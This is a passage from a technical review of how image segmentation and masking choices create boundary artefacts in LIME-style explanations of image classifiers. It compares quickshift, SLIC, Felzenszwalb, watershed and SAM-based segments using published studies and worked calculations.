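The main drawback of layer masking is that it needs full access to a convolutional network and a masked version of every layer. It is also a poor choice for networks trained on images with grey patches. For the ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation, the area under the accuracy curve for random squares was 0.723 with grey and 0.605 with layer masking. In the LIME experiment on EfficientNet, which had similar training, accuracy after removing the top 20 quickshift segments was 0.500 for grey and 0.661 for layer masking, although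 layer masking aligned better with the objects. Grey also did slightly better in the removal test on superpixels for DenseNet, which had no such training.

For vision transformers, dropping tokens serves the same purpose, but it removes whole square patches and so cannot follow an irregular segment.

### Correcting the scores instead

The correction by Sridhar and colleagues, called MCal, leaves the mask edge where it is and adjusts the classifier's output. If $z$ is the list of logits for an altered picture, the corrected list is

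$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

The correction uses a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, chosen so that the corrected prediction for an altered picture matches the original prediction for the complete one as often as possible. The bias depends on how much of the picture is missing, so a separate correction is recommended for each fraction removed. The method needs only the classifier's logits. With a thousand classes, however, $W$ and $b$ contain 1,001,000 numbers and can easily overfit. Correcting each class separately reduces the total to 2,000.

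LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans improved after the correction, as measured by how well the highest-ranked patches preserved the original prediction. The experiments used square black patches, so they do not show how well the method works with superpixels. LILI, however, was developed and tested on superpixels.

A short calculation shows what this kind of correction can do for an explanation. Suppose LIME fits its surrogate model to the logits, with one correction for all copies. The fit is linear in the scores, so the corrected attributions for class $k$ are

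$$\beta'_k = \sum_c W_{kc}\,\beta_c,$$

where $\beta_c$ contains the original attributions for class $c$. The vector $b$ only changes the surrogate's constant term. The corrected map is therefore a weighted sum of the original maps for the different classes. Mixing them can cancel an edge effect that appears in several maps, but it cannot take the effect out of one patch if the maps do not already distinguish that patch from the others.

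For example, suppose a scan has two possible classes, and two patches have attributions of 0.6 and 0.3 for "tumour" and −0.6 and −0.3 for "healthy". Even if the second patch's 0.3 comes entirely from a mask edge, every weighted sum of the two maps gives that patch half the importance of the first. Separate corrections for different removal fractions are not limited to weighted sums, but they still use only the class scores. Two copies of the scan with the same scores and the same fraction removed therefore get the same correction, even if one has lost the tumour and the other has only gained an edge.

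## Which segmentation algorithm and settings reduce boundary artefacts?

No segmentation algorithm reduces boundary artefacts for every classifier and kind of image. In the AttributionLab experiment, LIME found the relevant pixels better with quickshift than with Felzenszwalb's algorithm. In a study of blood smears, Felzenszwalb's algorithm did better than quickshift with default settings, but quickshift did slightly better after tuning. Settings can therefore matter more than the algorithm. The main trade-off is in segment size, since large segments tend to cross the object's contour, while small ones create more mask edge and require more altered copies of the image.

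### Quickshift

Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, represents each pixel by five numbers, two for position and three for colour. The colours are usually in Lab, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation* (Garreau, 2022) describes the algorithm as follows:

1. For each pixel, quickshift adds up $\exp(-d^2/2k^2)$ over the pixels in a surrounding window, where $d$ is the distance in the five numbers and $k$ is the kernel size. The window reaches $3k$ pixels in each direction. The sum, called the density, is high where many similar pixels lie close together.
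2. It links each pixel to the nearest pixel in the window that has a higher density.
3. It cuts every link longer than the maximum distance $d_m$. The pixels that remain linked form a segment.

Users cannot request a number of segments, but Garreau derives how many to expect in a flat, slightly noisy area of $A$ pixels. For a slightly simplified version of the algorithm, the expected number is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \approx \frac{A}{\pi d_m^2}\ \text{ if } d_m \le 3k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[N] \approx \frac{A}{36k^2}\ \text{ if } d_m > 3\sqrt{2}\,k,$$

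with a gradual transition in between. Doubling both settings therefore leaves about a quarter as many segments. Garreau's rule of thumb for real pictures is that multiplying either setting by $\kappa$ divides the number by roughly $\kappa^2$. In flat areas, however, the formula implies that raising only one of them stops helping once the other becomes the limit.

Quickshift's default settings differ between packages, and so does the number of segments they produce. LIME's code uses a kernel size of 4, a maximum distance of 200 and a colour ratio of 0.2. The defaults in scikit-image's Python module *skimage.segmentation*, which provides the algorithm, are 5, 10 and 1.0. VisuaLIME, a separate LIME package, uses 5, 6 and 0.7. For a flat picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the formula gives about 90, 160 and 440 segments respectively.

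LIME's maximum distance setting of 200 has no effect on ordinary photographs. The search window reaches only 12 pixels each way, so two linked pixels are at most 17 pixels apart. The most different colours on a screen are about 260 Lab units apart, which the ratio of 0.2 reduces to 52. The combined distance between linked pixels therefore can't exceed about 55. Getting larger segments in LIME requires a larger kernel size, and computing time grows with the square of the kernel size.

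Quickshift multiplies the colour values by the colour ratio before it measures distances. Suppose a wing and the sky differ by 10 Lab units. With a ratio of 0.2, this difference counts as 2, so a wing pixel is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2} \approx 2.2$ away from the adjacent sky pixel, which is closer than a wing pixel 3 steps away. If the sky pixel also has a higher density, quickshift links the wing pixel to it and the segment straddles the contour. With a ratio of 1, the sky pixel is about 10 away. A higher ratio reduces straddling at faint contours, but segments also follow texture more closely, which makes their outlines longer and more ragged.

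Quickshift reliably finds sharp boundaries, but it splits flat areas into more segments than necessary. In one of Garreau's examples, scikit-image's defaults cut a fairly uniform region into 56 superpixels. LIME then has to estimate 56 coefficients for this one region. If masked segments are filled with black, the boundaries between these superpixels also become mask edges in many of the perturbed copies.

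The image border also affects the result, because a pixel there has only about half a window of neighbours and therefore a lower density. In a flat area, this should make quickshift link pixels near the border to pixels deeper in the image, so segments there may extend further inwards than those elsewhere.

Quickshift adds tiny random numbers to the densities to break ties. scikit-image uses the same random seed every time, but according to LIME's documentation, LIME draws a new seed between 0 and 1,000 unless the user sets one. The seed should matter little in a photograph with ordinary camera noise, but in a perfectly uniform area, such as the blank background of a product picture, the random numbers determine where the segments lie. Two LIME runs may then differ in their segments as well as in their random copies.

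### SLIC

SLIC lets the user request an approximate number of segments. For a picture of $N$ pixels and $K$ segments, it places $K$ centres on a grid with a spacing of $S = \sqrt{N/K}$ pixels and moves each centre to the flattest spot within a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, so that it does not start on an edge. It assigns each pixel to the closest centre nearby, moves each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, and repeats both steps. At the end, it attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring segment. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the distance as

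$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in pixels and $m$ is the compactness. Higher compactness gives position more weight and makes the segments squarer.

For example, dividing a picture 224 pixels wide into 49 segments gives $S = 32$. Suppose a feather pixel lies 8 pixels from the centre of a sky segment and 24 pixels from the centre of the wing's segment. Its colour differs by 40 from the sky's and by 5 from the wing's. With scikit-image's default compactness of 10, the distances are 40.1 to the sky and 9.0 to the wing, so the pixel joins the wing. With a compactness of 100, they are 47.2 and 75.2, so it joins the sky. The pixel switches segments at a compactness of about 56. If its colour differed from the sky's by only 10, it would switch at about 12, just above the default.

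scikit-image advises trying values such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 before refining the choice, because the right compactness depends strongly on the contrast. Greyscale pictures need particular care. SLIC rescales them to values between 0 and 1 and does not convert them to Lab, so the largest possible colour difference is 1. At the distances in the example, any compactness above 1.4 would then override even a step from black to white, and the default of 10 would produce near-squares that ignore the content. LIME avoids this by converting greyscale pictures to RGB first, but anyone who segments a scan or radar image separately can run into it.

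SLIC can also merge small features into larger segments. By default, scikit-image merges any segment smaller than half the expected size into a neighbour. With 49 segments, this limit is 512 pixels, so the goldfinch's red patch of 60 pixels could not have its own segment, however strongly it stood out. The user must request about 420 segments or more for the limit to fall below 60 pixels.

### Felzenszwalb's algorithm and compact watershed

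Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel as its own segment and merges neighbours, beginning with the most similar. It merges two segments $C_1$ and $C_2$ if the smallest difference across their shared boundary is no larger than

$$\min\left(\text{Int}(C_1) + \frac{\text{scale}}{|C_1|},\ \text{Int}(C_2) + \frac{\text{scale}}{|C_2|}\right).$$

$\text{Int}(C)$ is the largest difference the algorithm accepted while building segment $C$, and $|C|$ is the number of pixels in it. The scale setting makes small segments easier to merge, but its effect weakens as they grow, so it controls their final size only indirectly. For example, a flat sky can become one huge segment while a patch of grass next to it splits into dozens.

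Because this rule uses only the smallest difference, one blurred stretch of outline can make the wing merge with the sky, even if the contrast is high everywhere else.

The algorithm's other two settings are smoothing and minimum segment size. Smoothing the picture more before segmentation suppresses noise but can blur thin features into their surroundings. The minimum size forces smaller segments to merge, whatever their contrast. A minimum of 45 pixels, VisuaLIME's default, would allow the goldfinch's patch to remain a separate segment, but a minimum of 100 would not.

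Compact watershed treats edge strength in the image as the height of a landscape. It floods this landscape from starting points called markers, filling the lowest unfilled pixel first, and places a boundary where two floods meet. In ordinary watershed, these boundaries follow the ridges. The compact version also penalises pixels far from the marker, which gives the segments a more regular shape.

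Scikit-image spaces the markers evenly if the user specifies only their number. With 250 markers in an image 224 pixels wide, they are about 14 pixels apart, so a feature 8 pixels across may contain no marker. The feature then becomes part of a neighbouring segment, even if its outline is sharp.

The watershed line option in scikit-image can create an artefact by itself. It draws a line one pixel wide between segments and gives all these lines the label 0. LIME treats each label as a segment, so it would remove all the lines at once, leaving a web across the image.

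### What raising each setting does

The first table lists the defaults. LIME's own code specifies settings only for quickshift.

| Algorithm and settings | LIME | scikit-image | VisuaLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift: kernel size, maximum distance, colour ratio | 4, 200, 0.2 | 5, 10, 1.0 | 5, 6, 0.7 |
| SLIC: number of segments, compactness, smoothing | – | 100, 10, 0 | 250, 2, 1 |
| Felzenszwalb: scale, smoothing, minimum size | – | 1, 0.8, 20 | 250, 0.6, 45 |
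| Compact watershed: markers, compactness | – | one per local minimum, 0 | 250, 0.001 |

The second table shows the usual effect of raising each setting while the others stay fixed. "Boundary length" means the total length of all boundaries between segments.

| Setting raised | Segment size | Boundary length | Straddling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift: kernel size | Larger | Shorter | More |
| Quickshift: maximum distance | Larger, until the window becomes the limit | Shorter | More |
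| Quickshift: colour ratio | Often smaller and less even | Longer | Less at faint contours |
| SLIC: number of segments | Smaller | Longer | Less area affected |
| SLIC: compactness | About the same | Shorter | More |
| Felzenszwalb: scale | Larger | Shorter | More |
| Felzenszwalb: smoothing | Usually larger | Shorter | More at thin or faint features |
| Felzenszwalb: minimum size | No very small segments | Shorter | More at small features |
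| Watershed: number of markers | Smaller | Longer | Less area affected |
| Watershed: compactness | More even | Shorter | More |

On average, half of the total boundary length between segments becomes mask edge in each perturbed copy LIME makes, whatever the segments' shape. Shorter boundaries therefore create less mask edge, but most changes that shorten them also increase straddling, where a segment crosses an object's edge.

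Differences in segment count can confound comparisons between segmentation algorithms. In scikit-image's demonstration on one photograph, Felzenszwalb's algorithm produced 194 segments, SLIC 196, compact watershed 256 and quickshift 695. If quickshift did worse in a LIME experiment with these partitions, the reason could be the larger number of coefficients. For a fair comparison, the settings should first be adjusted until the counts are similar.

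### How many segments?

Square segments make the compromise easy to calculate. Suppose a round object 100 pixels across lies in a picture 224 pixels wide. Its outline crosses the lines of a grid with spacing $s$ about $400/s$ times, and so passes through about that many squares. In the last column of the table, the evidence is assumed to be spread evenly over the object. Halving the side of the squares then divides each coefficient by four, so LIME needs sixteen times as many copies to keep the same relative random error.

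| Side of squares | Segments | Share of picture in straddling squares | Average new edge in LIME's copies | Copies for equal relative precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 49 | 26% | 1,344 pixels | 1,000 |
| 16 pixels | 196 | 13% | 2,912 pixels | 16,000 |
| 8 pixels | 784 | 6% | 6,048 pixels | 256,000 |

Superpixels improve on the third column where they follow the object's contour, but they still have the other two problems. The estimate of the number of copies is rough because it assumes the surrogate model leaves the same amount of variation unexplained at every segment size. Compact evidence also needs fewer copies, because its coefficient does not shrink once the segments are smaller than the rest of the object.

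Real explanations also become less stable with finer segments. Telnoff and colleagues segmented scanned documents by combining boxes around the text with background grids of increasing fineness. From a 4 by 4 grid to a 30 by 10 grid, the rank correlation between repeated LIME runs fell from 0.843 to 0.615. The insertion score worsened from 0.522 to 0.266, but the deletion score improved from 0.133 to 0.090. The loss of stability is consistent with the calculation, but the experiment could not separate sampling noise from the effects of additional mask edges.

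The best segment size also depends on the fill. Fills that produce weak edges, such as inpainting, make small segments less harmful, but expanding the mask makes them more harmful. With squares 16 pixels wide and an expansion of 8 pixels, about 6 per cent of the picture remains visible on average, compared with 24 per cent for the 29-pixel squares in the earlier example.

### Agreement with people on blood smears

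Schallner and colleagues published an early comparison of segmentation algorithms for LIME in 2019. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise malaria in images of single blood cells, using a balanced set of 26,758 images, and it reached 96.4 per cent accuracy on test images. They selected 100 infected cells with only one visible sign of the parasite and marked that sign by hand. The network classified 85 of these cells correctly.

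For each of the 85, they compared the marked area with LIME's highest-scoring segment using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap.

| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's settings | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.856 | 0.183 |
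| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Compact watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |

Tuning raised quickshift's score by 0.37, about four times the gap between tuned quickshift and compact watershed. The main result is therefore that LIME's default settings suited these pictures badly. Schallner and colleagues chose every algorithm's settings to maximise the average overlap. They do not mention using separate pictures for tuning, so the scores probably overstate how well the same settings would work on new cells.

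The highest values are also hard to explain. If the marked sign covered 400 pixels, an overlap of 0.98 would allow only about 8 pixels of disagreement with a hand-drawn mark. Such values would be easy to reach if the calculation counted unmarked background as agreement. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, two regions of 400 pixels each that do not overlap still agree on 98.4 per cent of all pixels, so small segments would score well wherever they were. Schallner and colleagues describe the coefficient only as the similarity of two sets, so it is unclear whether background was counted.

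As with the expert's marks on the chest scans, even a reliable overlap would not show that the explanations were faithful to the classifier. The network might have relied on the colour of the whole cell or on its rim, and an explanation that correctly highlighted the rim would have scored close to zero. Choosing the settings by their overlap with human marks makes this problem worse, because it favours partitions that make it easy to highlight the region people expect.

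Schallner and colleagues expected compact watershed to do worse with large, uneven features, where Felzenszwalb's algorithm might do better, and they did not claim that compact watershed is best in general. They also planned a second comparison on tobacco plants, but abandoned it because the classifier reached only 50 per cent accuracy on the test images.

### More than 300 combinations compared

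Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested explanations against the classifier instead of against human marks. They used the first validation image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and three convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They combined different segments, sampling schemes, numbers of copies and scoring methods into more than 300 procedures, which required almost a billion predictions.

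They compared a grid of 7 by 7 squares with SLIC started from 49 centres, so the number of segments was about the same. For both, they filled removed segments with the mean colour of the ImageNet training pictures and softened the mask with a Gaussian filter (a weighted average over nearby pixels) with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. RISE usually softens a mask by enlarging a small grid, which does not work for irregular segments. On the square grid, the two ways of softening gave almost the same results.

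The soft mask also allowed them to give each pixel its own score. If $w_s$ is the score of segment $s$ and $M_s(u)$ is how strongly the removal of that segment affects pixel $u$, the pixel's score is

$$w(u) = \frac{\sum_s w_s M_s(u)}{\sum_s M_s(u)}.$$

A pixel on the boundary between segments with scores of 0.4 and 0 gets about 0.2, while pixels well inside either segment stay close to that segment's score. The score now changes gradually across the boundary, so the display no longer shows the evidence stopping at an exact line.

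Pihlgren and Främling rated the explanations by the area between the two removal curves, a measure that Blücher and colleagues had found more consistent than either curve alone. The table shows this area in per cent, averaged over the three networks and all the sampling schemes, and higher values are better. "Average drop" is the original class score minus the average score with the segment removed, and the RISE column uses the average score with the segment kept.

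| Segments and scores | LIME | SHAP | Average drop | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, one score per segment | 15.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Squares, one score per pixel | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per segment | 17.4 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, one score per pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 18.8 |

For LIME, changing from squares to SLIC added 2.4 points, and giving each pixel its own score added another 0.8. The four scoring methods differed by at most 1.3 points within a row. A study that compares LIME on superpixels with RISE on squares may therefore mostly measure the difference in segments.

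The number of random copies had a still larger effect. Averaged over all types of segment, LIME's result rose from 6.8 with 50 copies to 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with 4,000 or 8,000. With 49 segments and a constant term, LIME's linear model has 50 unknowns, so 50 copies leave none to spare for averaging out the noise. With the same 50 copies, the average drop reached 16.0. Better segments help little if there are too few copies for them.

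The test provides limited evidence about boundary artefacts. It covered pixels with the picture's mean colour, and the explanations also used a mean colour. Blücher and colleagues showed that a test favours explanations made with the same fill. SLIC segments and squares also leave different outlines when covered. All three networks are older convolutional designs, and SLIC's lead may be smaller for newer ones, since Balasubramanian and Feizi found that heavier training removes the disadvantage of squares.

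The smoothing also leaves some evidence in place, because a filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels removes only about 79 per cent of the content even at the centre of an isolated square 32 pixels wide. Pihlgren and Främling used only one amount of smoothing and one number of SLIC centres, so their results do not show which values are best. They also caution that an explanation that scores well in such a test may not be useful to people.

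### Averaging over several partitions

Averaging reduces the influence of any single partition. If $A_j(u)$ is the score of the segment that contains pixel $u$ in partition $j$, the average over $J$ partitions is

$$\bar{A}(u) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} A_j(u).$$

Averaging over shifted square grids produces the gradual decline already calculated for occlusion. The evidence is probably near the middle of the band this creates, but segment size limits how narrow averaging can make it.

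Averaging over more partitions requires more copies in total. When LIME keeps or hides each segment with equal probability, the random error of a coefficient is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{n-d-1}$, where $n$ is the number of copies, $d$ the number of segments and $\sigma$ the spread that the surrogate model leaves unexplained. One partition with 60 segments and 1,000 copies has an error of $0.065\sigma$. Ten such partitions with 100 copies each have individual errors of $0.32\sigma$, and averaging them only reduces the error to $0.10\sigma$. The average is therefore noisier than the single run, although it depends less on where the boundaries lie.

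Simple averages of the class score handle small samples better than a linear fit. RISE uses such averages, and its random shifts in effect give each copy its own partition. Pihlgren and Främling left out the shifts because shifting does not work for methods that need a fixed set of segments.

Averaging over different segment sizes, as XRAI does with its six scales, can show a small feature and a whole object in the same map. But LIME's coefficients grow with segment size. Suppose a segment of 2,000 pixels has a score of 0.4, and a finer partition divides it into four equal parts that score 0.1 each. The evidence per pixel is the same, yet the coarse partition contributes four fifths of the average. Dividing by area corrects this but makes the scores of small segments noisier. It is often clearer to average shifted partitions of one size and show different sizes separately.

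The partitions also need different boundaries. According to the documentation of VLFeat, an open-source vision library, quickshift's links form a tree, and the user can get finer or coarser segments by choosing which links to cut. This is a convenient way to get several scales, but every boundary in a coarse partition also appears in the finer ones, so averaging the partitions does not soften those boundaries.

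Superpixels have a similar limitation even when the partitions are not nested, because they tend to place a boundary on every strong contour. If black fill favours the sky over the wing in one partition, it will do so in most of the others, so averaging will not remove the bias. Shifted grids are a useful comparison because they place their boundaries regardless of contours.

### Why stability is not enough

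It is tempting to choose the settings that give the most stable explanations. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, in *SLICE*, showed how unstable LIME can be by repeating it 20 times on 100 photographs with two convolutional networks. Some segments counted as evidence for the class in one run and against it in another. To measure this, they calculate the sign entropy of each segment,

$$H = -p_+\log_2 p_+ - p_-\log_2 p_-,$$

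where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of a positive and a negative coefficient. A segment that is positive in 16 of 20 runs has an entropy of about 0.72, and one that never changes sign has an entropy of 0. A second measure compares the rankings from different runs and gives most weight to the top ranks.

One method drops segments whose sign is uncertain and replaces LIME's fill with blur, choosing the blur strength that gives the best surrogate fit. The explanations became much more consistent. But in the paper's illustration, the standard deviation of the blur ranged from 0.1 to 1 pixel, and a blur of 0.1 pixels leaves an image practically unchanged. Consistent scores can therefore reflect the classifier's reaction to a slight loss of sharpness rather than to the loss of the segment. A partition with only two segments would also produce stable scores without revealing much about the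 evidence the classifier used.

The fit of the surrogate model is another useful check that can mislead on its own. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) stresses that LIME's explanations mean something only if the surrogate approximates the original model. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate accounts for. Extra segments raise it automatically, so comparisons between partitions should use the adjusted version, as Bora and colleagues do for different strengths of blur:

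$$\bar{R}^2 = 1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-d-1}.$$

For a surrogate fitted to 1,000 perturbed copies of an image with an $R^2$ of 0.5, the adjusted $R^2$ is 0.47 with 60 segments but −0.64 with 695, the number that quickshift produced in scikit-image's demonstration. The 695-segment surrogate would have no predictive value despite having the same $R^2$.

### Choosing the settings before seeing the explanation

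Choosing the segmentation with the most convincing heatmap favours explanations that match expectations. The following procedure avoids this by choosing the settings on separate images, using a rule written down in advance. The numerical limits are examples, and the right ones depend on the task.

1. Set aside 20 to 50 pictures that resemble the ones to be explained but will not be among them. The visualime guide also recommends choosing a method on a representative set. Include faint contours, plain backgrounds and small objects if the task involves them.
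2. Decide how small a feature the explanation has to separate from its surroundings. A patch of 60 pixels in a 224-pixel picture would require more than 800 segments of equal size, which is too many for 1,000 copies. In that case, plan to split the highest-scoring segments in a second round, and fix the rule for splitting them now.
3. Choose the fill and fix the size of the picture at which segmentation takes place. Quickshift's settings are in pixels, so the same values produce about four times as many segments in a picture twice as wide.
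4. Prepare a few candidates with similar numbers of segments, for instance SLIC, quickshift and a square grid at 50, 100 and 200 segments each. SLIC is a convenient starting point because it controls the number directly. For SLIC, try several values of compactness.
5. Measure the candidates without using the classifier. Draw the object's outline and calculate how much of the picture lies in segments with at least a tenth of their pixels on each side of it. Also measure the total boundary length. The function for marking boundaries in scikit-image draws them two pixels thick by default, so counting the marked pixels gives roughly twice the length.
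6. Remove random segments and record how quickly the classifier abandons its original prediction. Reject candidates that soon produce unrelated answers such as "maze", or return to the choice of fill if all of them do.
7. Repeat the explanation with several random seeds, and raise the number of copies until the signs and ranks of the leading segments settle. Compare only the numerical results at this stage and leave the heatmaps closed. Reject candidates that would need more copies than the budget allows.
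8. Apply the rule. One possible rule is to take the partition with the shortest boundaries among those with less than 15 per cent of the picture in straddling segments, a rank correlation above 0.8 between runs and a positive adjusted $R^2$. If no candidate qualifies, change the fill or the budget before relaxing the limits.
9. Choose a second partition with different boundaries, such as a shifted grid, as a check. Then fix all the settings and explain the pictures of interest with both partitions, keeping the results even if they disagree.

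The probability of keeping a segment should also be fixed. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* used a probability of 0.7 with 1,200 copies, and filled removed segments with the picture's mean colour. Compared with a probability of 0.5, this keeps more of the picture and reduces the average length of mask edges by 16 per cent. But in the simplified model of mask edges, 40 per cent of the edge penalty remains in the coefficients at 0.7, whereas it cancels out at 0.5.

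### What to report

A reader needs the following details to repeat an explanation and judge how much it depends on the partition:

- the segmentation algorithm, the software version, every setting including those left at their defaults, and the random seed
- the size of the picture during segmentation and any smoothing or colour conversion
- the number of segments and their smallest, median and largest areas
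- the total boundary length and, where an outline of the object is available, the share of the picture in straddling segments
- the fill, any softening or expansion of the mask, the number of copies and the probability of keeping a segment
- the weighting of the copies, and whether the surrogate model predicts probabilities or logits
- the adjusted $R^2$ and the variation in signs and ranks between runs
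- whether the scores belong to segments or pixels, and whether they are totals or averages over area
- the pictures and the rule used to choose the settings, with the candidates that failed
- the results for the second partition, including any region whose importance changed

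## Do segments that follow whole objects solve the problem?

Segments that follow whole objects solve only part of the problem. They reduce straddling, and people find the explanations more convincing. But removing such a segment leaves an object-shaped gap that may reveal what was there, and a single score for an object does not show which part of it mattered. Partitions that follow objects or text can also have fewer or larger segments than the alternatives, and that alone can improve the results.

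### Outlines drawn by hand

Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2022) present *LIMEcraft*, a version of LIME in which a person outlines the object. While working with medical images, they noticed that LIME "prefers sharp boundaries between superpixels". With quickshift, a skin lesion that fades into its surroundings can share a segment with healthy skin. They describe similar trouble with partly hidden objects, noisy pictures and strong patterns such as zebra stripes. They support these observations with example pictures but do not measure how often the problem occurs.

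In LIMEcraft, the user draws an outline or loads a ready-made mask, for instance from a dataset with marked lung lesions. A clustering algorithm called K-means then divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately into smaller segments, so no segment crosses the outline. The program suggests how many segments to use on each side to keep them all similar in size. If a lesion fills a fifth of the picture and the user wants 50 segments, it suggests 10 inside and 40 outside.

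Dividing the lesion into ten segments also makes its silhouette less likely to appear, because LIME removes all ten together in only one of 1,024 copies on average. If the lesion were a single segment, its silhouette would appear in half of the copies. However, dividing the lesion creates more mask edge inside it.

LIMEcraft also lets users change the colour, size, position or rotation of the outlined area and see how the prediction changes. Hryniewska and colleagues tested this on a picture of a mole with a MobileNet (a small convolutional network) that was 64.6 per cent accurate across seven types of lesion. The network originally gave "mole" a probability of 54.8 per cent. After they changed the colour, it predicted a benign keratosis with a probability of 99.8 per cent. Enlarging the lesion lowered the probability of "mole" by only 8.5 percentage points, but that made melanoma the most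 likely class. Removing the hairs lowered the probability of "mole" to 33.5 per cent, and melanoma was again the most likely class.

Such edits can show which property of the lesion matters, whereas removing a segment takes away its colour, texture and shape all at once. But these results come from one image, and the edits may introduce artefacts of their own.

A hand-drawn outline also depends on what the user expects to matter. A user who assumes the classifier relies on the lesion is unlikely to outline a ruler next to it.

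### Segments from Segment Anything

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, replace the person with SAM (Segment Anything), the network that outlines whole objects. Their method, DSEG-LIME, works as follows:

1. **Outline everything.** SAM receives a grid of 32 by 32 points and proposes regions around them. These regions can overlap.
2. **Drop small regions.** DSEG-LIME discards every region with fewer than 500 pixels.
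3. **Build a hierarchy.** For each pair of regions, it calculates the share of one that lies inside the other. If 950 of a jacket's 1,000 pixels lie inside the outline of a person, the share is 0.95. Above a chosen threshold, the jacket becomes a part of the person.
4. **Use the top level.** DSEG-LIME keeps only the regions that are not part of a larger one, and gives any leftover pixels to the nearest region.
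5. **Run LIME** on these segments.
6. **Split the leading segments, if desired.** In a second round, DSEG-LIME divides the highest-scoring segments into their parts and runs LIME again.

Assigning leftover pixels can bring back some straddling, because a strip of grass that SAM missed may join the segment of the animal beside it. The size limit also rules out very small features, such as the goldfinch's 60-pixel red patch, which could not become its own segment in either round.

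In the latest version of the paper, Knab and colleagues tested DSEG-LIME on 100 selected images, 97 real and three AI-generated. They tuned four classical algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM, an average of 21 per image. LIME used 256 copies and filled removed segments with their mean colours. Each explanation highlighted up to three segments with unusually high scores.

The table shows their results for plain LIME and EfficientNetB4, a convolutional network. "Class kept" is the number of images that kept their predicted class when only the highlighted segments remained, and "class changed" is the number that lost it when those segments were removed. Higher is better for both. Incremental deletion removes segments in order of importance until the class changes and measures the area under the confidence curve, so lower is better.

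| Segments | Class kept | Class changed | Incremental deletion | Share of image highlighted | Average user rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, whole objects | 77 | 72 | 1.12 | 17% | 4.16 |
| SAM, second round | 63 | 45 | 1.29 | 16% | – |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 0.81 | 15% | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 1.57 | 12% | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 1.49 | 12% | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 0.79 | 12% | 2.59 |

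SAM's clearest advantage is in the number of images that changed class. Watershed kept the class slightly more often than SAM, and both watershed and SLIC did better than SAM on incremental deletion. But SAM had the best incremental deletion scores, between 0.44 and 0.50, with three modified versions of LIME.

The size of SAM's advantage also depends on the classifier. For EfficientNetB4, removing the segments highlighted with SAM changed the predicted class of 33 more images than removing those highlighted with SLIC. The difference was 16 images for ResNet-101, 8 for a vision transformer and 3 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

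For all four classifiers, SAM's explanations covered more of the image than SLIC's, and removing a larger area tends to change more predictions, whatever it contains. Knab and colleagues also tested segments from DETR, an older object-detection network, on 50 images. They observe that these segments often did not match recognisable objects. Even so, removing the highlighted segments changed the predicted class of 34 images, compared with 21 for SLIC. The DETR explanations covered 34 per cent of the image and the SLIC ones 15 per cent, so the larger area is a plausible reason for the difference.

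The size of the highlighted area does not fully explain DSEG-LIME's advantage. When DSEG-LIME split the leading objects into parts, the highlighted share stayed almost the same, but the number of images whose predicted class changed fell from 72 to 45. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from removing an entire object at once, which is a good way to change a prediction but reveals little about which part of the object the classifier used.

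For the user ratings, 87 people, 59 recruited online and 28 near the research group, each judged explanations of 20 images. They rated the SAM version best in 1,042 of 1,740 cases, or 60 per cent. They judged how well each picture explained the predicted class, so a neatly outlined dog would seem to explain "dog" well even if the classifier had used the lawn. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the classifier works.

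### Text boxes on scanned documents

On a scanned page, the meaningful units are usually blocks of text. Telnoff and colleagues therefore used text-recognition software to draw a box around each piece of text and treated the boxes as segments. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 scans in 16 categories from the RVL-CDIP dataset. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses. LIME filled removed segments with black and used between 100 and 8,000 altered copies.

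In the table, consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs, and fit is the surrogate model's $R^2$. Deletion is the only column where lower is better.

| Segments | Consistency | Fit | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid without text boxes | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
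| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 background grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text lists the plain grid's deletion score as 0.389 instead of 0.126 and swaps the scores of SLIC and quickshift.

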